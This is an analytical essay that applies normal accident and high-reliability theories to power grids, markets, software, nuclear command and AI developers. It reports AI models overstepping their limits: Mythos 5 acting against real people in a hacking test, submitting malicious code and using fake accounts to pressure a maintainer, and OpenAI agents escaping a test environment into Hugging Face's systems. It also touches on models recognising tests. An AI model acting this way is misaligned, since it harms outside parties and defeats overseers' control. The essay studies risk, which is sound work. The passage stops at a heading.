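Habits learned from past errors can also mislead people. Experienced listeners on an aircraft carrier notice when a routine sounds wrong, but an attacker who knows the routine can try to make everything sound right. Staff who have seen many faulty sensors and no sabotage tend to assume that the next strange reading comes from another faulty sensor. The assumption is hard to give up because it is nearly always correct.

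High-reliability practices also depend on trust. On a flight deck, anyone can stop operations without fear of punishment. If a crew normally made ten justified stops a month and a hostile insider added ninety false ones, only one stop in ten would reflect a real danger, and people would start to hesitate. Punishing false alarms would discourage honest sailors as well as the insider.

Error reports raise a similar problem, because an enemy could use them. Keeping them secret makes it harder to learn from them, as Sagan found with near misses. An organization can reduce this problem by sharing the lessons widely and the technical details only with people who need them, but it will still lose some of the openness that the Berkeley researchers admired.

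### Perrow's answer: smaller targets

Perrow later extended his work to deliberate harm. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) lists a 1996 conference paper on protecting critical infrastructure, and he made his main proposal in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007). He argues that organizations will never prevent every disaster, so society should also reduce the damage any one disaster can do. He wants to break up concentrations of dangerous substances and other stores of energy, of people living in risky places, and of economic and political power.

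One of his examples is the railway tank car, which can carry ninety tons of chlorine through an American city. He says that a release could endanger up to seven million people, whether a storm, an accident or a bomb caused it. He gave the figure as one million in a short article for Communications of the ACM the same year, so the number is uncertain. Smaller loads and routes that avoid cities would help in all three cases, without anyone having to predict which was coming.

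Perrow thought terrorism was a smaller threat than natural disasters or industrial accidents, and he would have recommended the same changes even if it disappeared. He also admitted that these changes would not help with everything. Dams are hard to shrink, and some biological and radiological weapons could cause such widespread harm that the size of the target would not matter.

Reviewers doubted that the plan would work. According to the review in American Scientist (2008), spreading people and industry out would only move the risk to other places or times. In *Risky business*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Lewis Branscomb pointed out that firms concentrate their operations to gain economies of scale, and that they cannot judge the risk of an attack without intelligence that governments do not share with them. In a more favourable review, *The Next Catastrophe*, Stockton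 (2007) noted that Perrow's rail proposals would disrupt railways more than the government's own plan and cost more in the near term.

Perrow expected political resistance, but claimed that breaking up the electricity industry would "barely decrease efficiency". Some reform also seemed politically possible. Stockton reports that in 2007 both houses of Congress voted to let states set stricter rules for chemical plants, although the industry and the White House opposed it.

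The objection about moving the risk is partly right. Suppose a company replaces one store of 100 tons of a chemical with ten stores of 10 tons, each with the same yearly chance of a leak as the old one. The company should expect ten times as many leaks, each a tenth as large, so the average yearly loss stays the same. But the worst single leak is much smaller, which matters most to someone trying to prevent a catastrophe.

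A large site may also be able to afford better security. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into the well-guarded large store but a 5% chance of getting into a small one. If the attacker can make only one attempt, dispersal still halves the expected loss, because success is five times as likely but does a tenth of the damage. Dispersal is much less useful when the smaller targets share a weakness. If all ten stores have the same flaw, an attacker who finds it can get into every one, and the chance of losing everything rises from 1% to 5%.

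### Variety in software

Millions of computers run the same software and so share its weaknesses. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2011), Perrow recommends building software from separate modules with limited connections between them, so that an intruder who gets into one cannot easily reach the rest. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he connects this to normal accident theory, arguing that modular systems have looser coupling and less interactive complexity.

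His evidence comes mainly from research by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change in one part of a program affected other parts. Changes usually spread less in open-source programs, which many scattered volunteers write, than in programs written by one company's team. But one team's deliberate redesign made the Mozilla web browser more modular than a version of the Linux operating system, so companies can build modular software if they choose to. The researchers did not study attacks, and Perrow's inference that modularity also limits the damage from intruders is plausible but unproven.

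Perrow blamed much of the danger on Microsoft, whose products then ran on about 90% of personal computers, though he admitted he could not prove the company was responsible. He thought Microsoft preferred integrated designs because they kept out competitors' programs, but he conceded that such designs are often cheaper and faster to build.

Perrow's article also contains some evidence in favor of concentration. He describes the industrial software of SAP and IBM, two very large suppliers, as apparently very secure and reliable, because customers use it constantly and the suppliers work closely with them. A small firm might struggle to offer the same testing and support. Size seems to improve security when customers demand security, and Perrow complained that too few of Microsoft's customers did.

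He then asks why Microsoft's dominance had not already led to a disaster, and answers that computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, firewalls and protective software. Causing a nuclear meltdown would take "extraordinary resources" and would still affect only one target. He calls the internet "a remarkably robust distributed system", yet ends the article by warning that virtually all critical infrastructure in the United States is at risk. These two statements are compatible only if he means that any one system could fail, not that all would fail together.

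### From disruption to catastrophe

An attack can succeed without causing a catastrophe. A disruption stops a service until people restore it, usually within hours or days. Lasting damage means deaths or the loss of things that take months or years to replace. A global catastrophe harms a large share of the world's population or leaves civilization struggling to recover.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish even a civilization-scale catastrophe from permanent outcomes such as extinction. They argue that the initial failure, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover each need a separate explanation. Evidence that an AI could black out a city is therefore not enough to show that it could bring down a civilization.

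Normal accident theory mostly explains how a few small faults can bring down a whole plant or other single system. High-reliability theory is about whether people catch the faults in time and, if not, whether they can keep a disruption from becoming lasting damage. Perrow's later work on concentration covers how much damage one failure can do. None of this explains how a large number of separate systems could fail together and stay down, and Perrow thought his theory was less suited to loose networks.

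Most disasters stay local partly because other regions can send food, engineers and spare parts. Perrow also cites decades of research showing that panic and looting are rare in disasters and that ordinary citizens respond first, often inventively. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) compares predictions of social chaos after a cyberattack with the historical evidence. So far, no attack on infrastructure has come close to causing a global catastrophe.

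This history is reassuring, but most of those attackers wanted money, information or a limited military advantage. Suppose one successful attack in ten causes lasting damage, and one in a thousand of those leads to a global catastrophe. Then one successful attack in 10,000 would cause a global catastrophe. But the one-in-a-thousand figure no longer applies if an attacker keeps going and obstructs the recovery. If it rose to one in fifty, one successful attack in 500 would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows the real figures or can infer them from past accident rates.

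An infectious disease could also cause a global catastrophe without first bringing down any plant or network. It can spread between countries whose power grids and computers are not connected. Perrow's two properties would then matter mainly for the response, for example if hospitals relied on a single supplier for a medicine they suddenly needed.

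## Which theory fits the systems an advanced AI might attack

An AI that attacked human infrastructure, for its own ends or on someone's orders, might target electricity grids, financial markets, widely used software or nuclear command. Each of the first three has had a large failure since 2010 that investigators later explained in detail. None was an attack, so they are better evidence of how failures spread and how people recover than of how hard it would be to cause one deliberately.

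### Electricity grids

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. This was the worst blackout on the European grid in over twenty years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators.

Generators switch off automatically when the voltage gets too high, to avoid damage. But many Spanish generators had also been helping to hold the voltage down, so each one that switched off raised it for the rest. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation shut down near Granada. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 megawatts shut down near Badajoz, followed by 928 more a second after that. By 12:33:21, Spain's main lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected. The first three losses totaled about 2,000 megawatts, equal to only 6% of the roughly 31,500 megawatts of demand that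 Spain and Portugal eventually lost, according to Digital Substation.

Engineers had designed the grid's automatic defences for power shortages, when they cut off some customers to save the others. That morning the grid had too much voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Operators could also lower the voltage with devices called shunt reactors, but they had to switch them by hand, and 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was disconnected just before the collapse. Earlier that day, swings in the grid had made the voltage too low, and operators had disconnected reactors to raise it.

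Perrow put power grids among the linear, tightly coupled systems on his chart, but the Iberian blackout suggests that a modern grid belongs with the complex ones. The blackout fits his definition of a system accident fairly well. Still, people could have found several of the causes by inspection. Some power stations did not control voltage as the rules required, many generators had the wrong protection settings, and Spain allowed a higher voltage than Portugal, which left less margin before generators cut out. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the remedies as technology that is already available, so another such blackout is not inevitable.

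Power grids meet only some of the conditions for high reliability. Grid controllers train constantly, and the public notices a failure at once. But the company that the Berkeley group studied in the 1980s ran most of its own power stations. Today's controllers depend on thousands of owners, including households with rooftop solar panels, and they cannot run drills with those households.

Power was back within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, which heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* calls a masterstroke for an outage of that size. The rest of Europe was almost unaffected. Switching off had spread the blackout, but it also protected the generators, so crews had working machines to restart.

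An attacker who wanted lasting damage would therefore have to destroy equipment. Suppose a country keeps 20 spare large transformers and can buy five more a month. Crews could replace 20 destroyed transformers from stock, but if an attack destroyed 100, the last replacement would arrive after 16 months. The number of spares may matter more than the grid's position on Perrow's chart.

AI models are getting better at the first part of such an attack. In May 2026, gentic.news reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every cyberattack simulation built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One simulation involved an industrial control system, and the same model had failed it in an earlier AISI test after getting stuck in the ordinary computer network that led to the controls. No staff defended the simulated networks,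 whereas a real grid has engineers who can cut off an intruder and run equipment by hand.

### Financial markets

On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5–6% in minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary quoted by TraderPlanet. Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the American futures regulator, wrote in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Traders were already nervous about Europe. Then one firm used a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were together worth over $4 billion.

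The program set its selling pace by trading volume and ignored the price. Fast-trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets spread the fall from futures to shares. Buyers withdrew. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that orders to buy a large fund tracking the same index fell to a quarter of their morning level.

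At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange automatically stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave buyers time to return. The company has an interest in this explanation, but the timing supports it. The program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose, so the lack of buyers probably did more harm than this one seller.

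Many trading firms also had their own automatic pauses. Stopping is sensible for a single firm that does not trust the prices it sees, but when many stop together, nobody is left to buy. Some shares briefly traded at a penny. The Spanish generators similarly each protected themselves at the expense of the others. Leveson and colleagues had likewise argued that letting a sailor halt a landing is safe only if the surrounding system can absorb the halt.

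After the crash, regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for any large share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. This loosened the coupling, as Perrow would have advised, but it also added new interactions. On 24 August 2015, a later version of the rule produced nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders could not easily price a fund when some of its shares had stopped trading, so the halts added to the confusion. Regulators and exchanges revised the rules only after that day exposed their flaws. Overall, the halts have probably helped.

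An exchange can resemble a high-reliability organization, with trained staff, spare computers and close supervision, but a whole market cannot, because its competing firms share no goal beyond making money. Normal accident theory better describes the 2010 crash, which involved fast, unexpected interactions between programs that each did what their owners intended.

Normal Accident Theory is a poor guide to how much harm a crash like the 2010 flash crash does. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and exchanges cancelled over 20,000 of the most abnormally priced trades. Physical damage, such as a burned transformer, can't be reversed this way. An attack that corrupted the records of who owns what, including the backups, would also be much harder to undo than a false price. Markets recover slowly when the losses are real, as they were in 2008, and a trading halt can't fix that.

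### Shared software

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed surgeries.

In its own analysis, CrowdStrike traced the crash to an update that told the software to read 21 pieces of information when the software supplied only 20. The fault had stayed hidden for months because earlier updates had never used the twenty-first, and a program that checked updates also had a fault. This combination of faults slightly resembles the accidents Perrow described, but it was a component failure accident because the sequence was short and a trial on a few ordinary computers would have exposed the problem.

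The CrowdStrike outage was large because many machines failed from a common cause. They all received the same bad file in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. They did not bring one another down, as the Spanish generators did. Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed. Perrow's later work on concentration explains this event better than his original theory does.

Recovery was slower than in the blackout because staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time. CrowdStrike said about 97% of the computers were running again after six days. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days, while its main American rivals recovered much sooner. The airlines did not use identical systems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that preparation can shorten an outage even when the original fault is the same.

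CrowdStrike could have sent the update to 1% of its customers first and waited a couple of hours. About 85,000 computers would then have crashed. But security updates are often meant to block attacks already under way, and the other 99% of customers would have waited without protection. As attackers get faster, companies will feel more pressure to update every machine at once, which also spreads mistakes fastest.

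AI is making this choice more pressing because it helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. In a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and fixed 43 of them. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that a Claude model had found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. The model turned only two of them into working attacks in several hundred attempts. A month later, Mozilla said it had fixed 271 flaws that a newer Claude model had found, but Anthropic reported that this model was also far better at writing attacks.

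This probably favours the defender of a browser, because Mozilla can fix a flaw once and send the repair to nearly every user within days. The advantage is weaker for hospital equipment and factory controls, whose owners often install repairs late, as many of WannaCry's victims did. If AI finds flaws faster than these owners install repairs, attackers can also use each published repair to learn where unrepaired systems are vulnerable.

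### The maintainer who said no

Attackers can also target the people who maintain software. In July 2026, AISI gave seven AI models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. AISI had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that these 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs.

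In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it only on an isolated system. AISI (2026) investigated the case further that October and found no resulting harm in the outside world.

Both people treated a small oddity as a sign of a larger problem, much as Weick and Sutcliffe would have hoped. But AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The fake accounts are also a good way to defeat a check that depends on several people's opinions, because a maintainer who hears from three supporters will usually count them as independent, and here one AI model was behind them all.

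The same approach has worked for a patient attacker. In 2024, a software engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small program that many Linux systems use. The attacker had spent about two years gaining the trust of its overworked volunteer maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was too slow. The engineer found the backdoor only because logging in took half a second longer than it should have.

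Suppose each maintainer rejects 99% of malicious changes. An attacker who tries 100 projects independently has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one. A human team would need a lot of time for 100 such campaigns, but an AI could run them in parallel. Even excellent vigilance within each project may therefore be too weak to keep an attacker out of all of them when there are thousands.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in similar situations that were entirely simulated. Six sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When Mythos 5 held back, it usually cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, rather than the harm it would do. The ordinary obstacles to acting online were therefore a partial safeguard, and a more capable model would be stopped by fewer of them. Newer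 Claude models attacked less often but recognized more often that they were being tested, so it's unclear how much safer they are.

High-reliability theory fits the maintainer better than it fits the software industry, because he could refuse without asking anyone and refusing was safe. But many maintainers have no budget, no training and no colleague to take over when they are tired, whereas the organizations the Berkeley researchers studied had plenty of all three.

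### Nuclear command

Nuclear command consists of the sensors, communications and people through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. It is complex because it has to combine uncertain signals from many sources. It is loosely coupled in peacetime, when officers can usually wait and check, and tightly coupled in a crisis. A missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and a president who wanted to respond before it landed might have less than ten minutes to decide. Submarines loosen the coupling because they would survive a first strike, so a leader who has them can wait.

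The military has the money and discipline of a high-reliability organization, but Sagan found that secrecy and blame often kept it from learning from its near misses. It also can't practise a real nuclear crisis, and it can't undo a launch because missiles can't be recalled.

Governments have so far promised to keep people in charge of using nuclear weapons. Congress stated in its defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use these weapons requires human action. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions but keep authority with humans.

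These promises cover the order to launch much more than the information behind it. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues that AI could raise the danger even outside nuclear command, for example in systems that gather intelligence or advise commanders. A person who must decide in ten minutes has little chance to question what such a system reports.

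AI could also make warnings less independent. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false warning on a given day. If they are independent, the chance that both give a false warning that day is one in a million. If leaders instead see both through a single AI system that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting an attack that is not there, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 11 in a million, eleven times as high, even though the AI is a hundred times less likely to give a false warning than either sensor.

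In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models readily threatened and used nuclear weapons, though all-out attacks were rare, and none ever chose to give way. These results are a reason not to take a model's advice in a real crisis, but they are weak evidence about what governments will do, since the crises were set in an invented world and no government has proposed letting models decide.

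An attacker would probably find it easier to deceive the people in nuclear command than to take control of the weapons. Perrow's theory fits this system better than high-reliability theory does, at least in a crisis. No accidental launch is on record, however, so this judgement rests mostly on near misses and reasoning.

| System | Complexity | Coupling | Conditions for high reliability | Recovery | Better fit |
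|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Electricity grids** | High | Tight within a region, looser between regions | Partly hold; too many owners to train together | 12–16 hours in 2025; a year or more if large equipment is destroyed | Normal accident theory for the collapse, high-reliability theory for the recovery |
| **Financial markets** | High | Very tight; trading halts loosen it | Hold at some exchanges, not among competing traders | Under an hour in 2010; years when losses are real | Normal accident theory |
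| **Shared software** | Varies; fairly low in the 2024 outage | Tight among machines that update together | Vary from well-funded firms to one tired volunteer | About a week for most machines in 2024 | Neither alone; shared causes explain the scale |
| **Nuclear command** | High | Loose in peacetime, very tight in a crisis | Money and drill, but little openness | None after a launch | Normal accident theory, on thin evidence |

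### How writers on AI risk use the two pictures

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside draw on both schools in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They use Perrow's argument to explain why accidents with complex technology are hard to avoid, and they recommend the habits of high-reliability organizations to AI developers. Their view of the outside world is closer to Perrow's view that complex systems are fragile. They expect AI to make attacks on infrastructure cheaper, faster and harder to trace, and they warn of a "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict as quickly as trading programs drove down stock prices in 2010.

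A five-second pause helped stop the flash crash because one exchange could impose it on everybody. Two hostile armies have no shared authority that could impose a pause, which makes the military case worse. But armies do not have to let machines respond to each other within seconds, and the promises about nuclear weapons are an attempt to avoid that. The danger depends on how tightly governments choose to couple these systems, which they are still deciding.

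Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. They worry that failures will no longer be isolated if essential institutions come to rely on the same AI models, which is the CrowdStrike problem on a larger scale. They also describe a "capability–control gap" between what AI systems can do and what people can do to restrain them. But they argue that a widening gap is not enough to establish a catastrophe, since the remaining safeguards may still be adequate, and they give no probability of extinction. Their paper lists what someone who believes the world is fragile would need to prove, which makes it nearly as useful to sceptics.

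*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for the other side. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its largest effects to take decades. Their main approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, by which they mean the ability to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They would defend against misuse mainly at the places an attacker might target and rely less on restricting AI models. They also fear that confining powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, much as Perrow feared concentration in software.

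The Iberian blackout and the flash crash give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because people restored both systems within a day. But no one was trying to prevent either recovery. To apply their argument to a hostile AI, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that people can still restore a system when an attacker studies the recovery and strikes again.

Their argument about slow change is also less reassuring for defenders than for workers worried about their jobs. Hospitals and utilities may take years to adopt a new technology because of budgets, regulations and old equipment, while a criminal group has few of these obstacles. Even if AI could benefit both sides equally, it would be dangerous for defenders to take five years longer to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome. Someone could accept their median and still worry a great deal about the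 worst 5% of outcomes, where most of the catastrophic risk would be.

People who assume the world is fragile have more to prove, and what they need to prove differs by system. For grids, they need evidence that an AI could destroy equipment faster than people can replace it. For markets, they need evidence that it could ruin records as well as prices. For software, it would have to get into many unrelated products, since even CrowdStrike's mistake reached fewer than 1% of Windows computers. For nuclear command, it would have to deceive leaders despite checks that are meant to be independent. An AI that can find flaws in most software would make the software attack easier and might help with the others, but nobody has demonstrated any of the four on a live system.

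Resilience is worth paying for under either theory. Spare transformers, offline copies of financial records and staged updates would limit the damage from an accident or an attack, though they would do little about a nuclear war.

### From local failure to civilizational loss

Sienicki and Sienicki describe six steps from a dangerous AI process to a permanent loss for humanity. The process has real effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, the result is a catastrophe for civilization, recovery fails, and the loss becomes permanent. They add that the steps can overlap, and that humans could also lose control gradually by handing over decisions, without any disaster.

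Estimating a probability for each step and multiplying them can badly understate the risk, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose each of six steps has an 18% chance of success. Multiplying gives about 1 in 29,000. But the 18% could be an average over two possibilities: a 90% chance that the AI is weak and has a 10% chance at each step, and a 10% chance that it is strong and has a 90% chance at each step. The overall probability is then about 5%, roughly 1,500 times higher. An AI that can get past the first barrier is probably good at getting past the others too, so this is another case of common-cause failure, with the attacker as the common cause.

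The evidence on infrastructure alone still favours the robust side. If an attacker repeated the 16-hour Iberian blackout every week, people would lack power about 10% of the time. That would be very costly and would kill some people, but it would not destroy a country. South Africans lost power for hours on most days of 2023 and kept their economy and government running, although their cuts followed a published schedule that let people plan. To keep a region without power permanently, an attacker would have to succeed again every few hours against operators who had been alerted, or wreck equipment on a large scale.

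Losing several systems together would be much worse than losing them one at a time. Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France and Morocco. If those countries had also lost power, Spain would have had to rely on its own stations that can start without outside power. Repair crews need telephones and fuel, telephone masts need electricity once their batteries run down, and fuel suppliers need a way to take payment. A failure across a whole continent might therefore last many times longer than a failure in one country, but nobody knows how much longer because one has never happened.

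Even a very long blackout would not cause human extinction, since people live in many places and some of them depend little on a grid. Nuclear war needs fewer steps because it does its damage directly. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people, though other scientists think that less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. To help start such a war, an AI would need only to mislead a few people for about half an hour, whereas to prolong a blackout it would have to overcome repair crews around the world.

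## AI developers and teams of AI agents as hazardous organizations

The developer of a misbehaving AI would have to deal with it before a power grid operator or a stock exchange did. The developer's staff train and test the model, monitor what it does and guard the computers it runs on. If they do this badly, the AI may reach other systems before anyone knows that something is wrong.

This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing combined several security flaws to escape their test environment, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

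Perrow classed research firms as complex but loosely coupled, and thought their surprises harmless to people outside the firm. AI developers fit that description less and less. Their agents can act on the internet within seconds. Developers also use each model to help build the next, so a hidden fault in one could affect its successor.

### How the theories entered writing on AI

By 2018, writers on AI were using both theories. Maas (2018) took Perrow's side in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, arguing that AI systems are opaque, full of software errors and often too fast for a person to stop. He added that because the systems are opaque, people may not recognize near misses and so cannot learn from them. He thought the danger was smaller where people carry out an AI's decisions slowly, as in criminal sentencing, or where everyone involved wants safety, as in hospitals, but he expected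 competition to remove both protections.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) reached a similar conclusion. They expected AI systems to become tightly coupled as different algorithms began to interact directly, and thought a normal accident was "only a matter of time". Like Perrow's "eventually", this prediction gives no rate that anyone could test.

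The computer scientist Dietterich (2018) started from high-reliability theory in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. He argued that a human organization deploys every AI system, and that in risky work the people and the AI together must form a high-reliability organization. His example is face recognition by the South Wales police, which found 234 wanted people at 15 deployments but also raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers at a public event can check each alarm by hand, but Dietterich doubted that the same software could work safely in police body cameras, because an officer facing an armed suspect cannot stop to check. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the organization around it cannot be reliable, which would rule out some uses altogether, much as Perrow would have.

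Dietterich also relays a report that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter in 2024, so adopting the practices once is evidently not enough.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, joined the two theories by combining Shrivastava's argument about time with Snook's practical drift. They also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. The count predates AI agents that could break into other companies' systems, so it is weak evidence of the present balance between accidents and attacks.

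### Developers against the conditions for high reliability

Like the organizations in the Berkeley studies, the leading AI developers have money, but the other conditions are harder for a developer to meet.

AI developers fall short of the Berkeley organizations most clearly in technical knowledge. Those organizations understood their equipment almost completely, but AI developers can only partly explain what the models they train are doing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". Engineers at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level in the core, but they knew what such a gauge should measure, whereas AI developers often don't know what to measure.

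The technology isn't stable either. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI therefore had at least one launch every three and a half months on average, while air traffic control barely changed in thirty years. Robinson wrote that his three and a half years made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Aircraft carriers also lose people quickly, but each new crew inherits much the same ship and a manual that incorporates lessons from earlier mistakes.

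Whether developers put safety above speed is more disputed. Robinson resigned in October 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "thrived by trial and error", that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Relying on trial and error rules OpenAI out under Rochlin's criteria, as it did the airlines. But Robinson's point about growing failures is more important, because the airlines could survive and study each crash.

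Robinson wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Careful planning is sound advice under either theory, but redundancy would help less if the layers were copies of one model, because they would have the same blind spots.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Delaying a release gives competitors an advantage, so the delay is better evidence than the statement that OpenAI takes safety seriously.

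Anthropic had a public resignation as well. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

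Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues meanwhile. He thought the 14-day wait mattered more, because if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. In Perrow's terms, the wait loosens the coupling between one model and the next. Two weeks is not much slack, and Amodei himself suggests that a law should start with 60 to 90 days.

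The evidence on reporting without fear is mixed. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and damaged trust, according to a statement quoted in 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, objected that the kind of information matters and that the company had disclosed too little about it. The case has little to do with safety if the researchers leaked trade secrets, but if they were raising an alarm, OpenAI punished the kind of openness for which the sailor who reported a lost tool was commended. Colleagues who cannot tell which happened may decide not to report problems.

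Hubinger's estimate suggests that Anthropic tolerates bad news better than that. But a company can tolerate a gloomy forecast more easily than a report of a fault that would stop next week's launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) finds that "no bad news" cultures and constant rush work are widespread in information technology, and recommends that organizations reward their habitual critics.

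AI developers get close scrutiny from the press but much less from expert inspectors. They write most of their own safety rules, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the access of an employee. They resemble the federal inspectors at American nuclear plants, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, while the plants cannot remove their inspectors. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer.

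### Drift or learning

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are already drifting towards failure. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happened before the Challenger accident. Engineers saw hot gas eroding the O-rings on several flights, but each shuttle returned safely, and they gradually came to accept the erosion.

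They identify four causes of such drift and find all of them in AI companies. Competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, and each launch without a disaster makes the next seem safer. Safety findings may not reach the people who decide on launches, and outside oversight is weak. They compare this weak oversight to that of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf.

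Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. Resignations and rewritten safety policies could also be signs of companies learning under difficult conditions, and AI developers are much more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were. They propose a useful test, which is to check whether safety policies change after new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or loosen when a rival gets ahead, which would suggest drift.

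Anthropic's delay counts slightly against drift on this test, because the company tightened a standard while its rivals were close behind. But it is one decision, which the company chose to publicize less than two weeks after its stock market debut. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay was just a natural gap between training runs, and outsiders cannot easily tell. A proper test would cover years of policy changes, including unannounced ones.

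Amodei's broader view is close to the Berkeley school's, but more confident. He writes that developers can never reduce the risks of AI to zero but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a belief in "operational excellence" plus moderate caution, and thinks it badly inadequate. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent AI with confidence. His argument is closer to Dulac and colleagues' point about gaps in engineering knowledge than to Perrow's.

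### Cheating that spreads between agents

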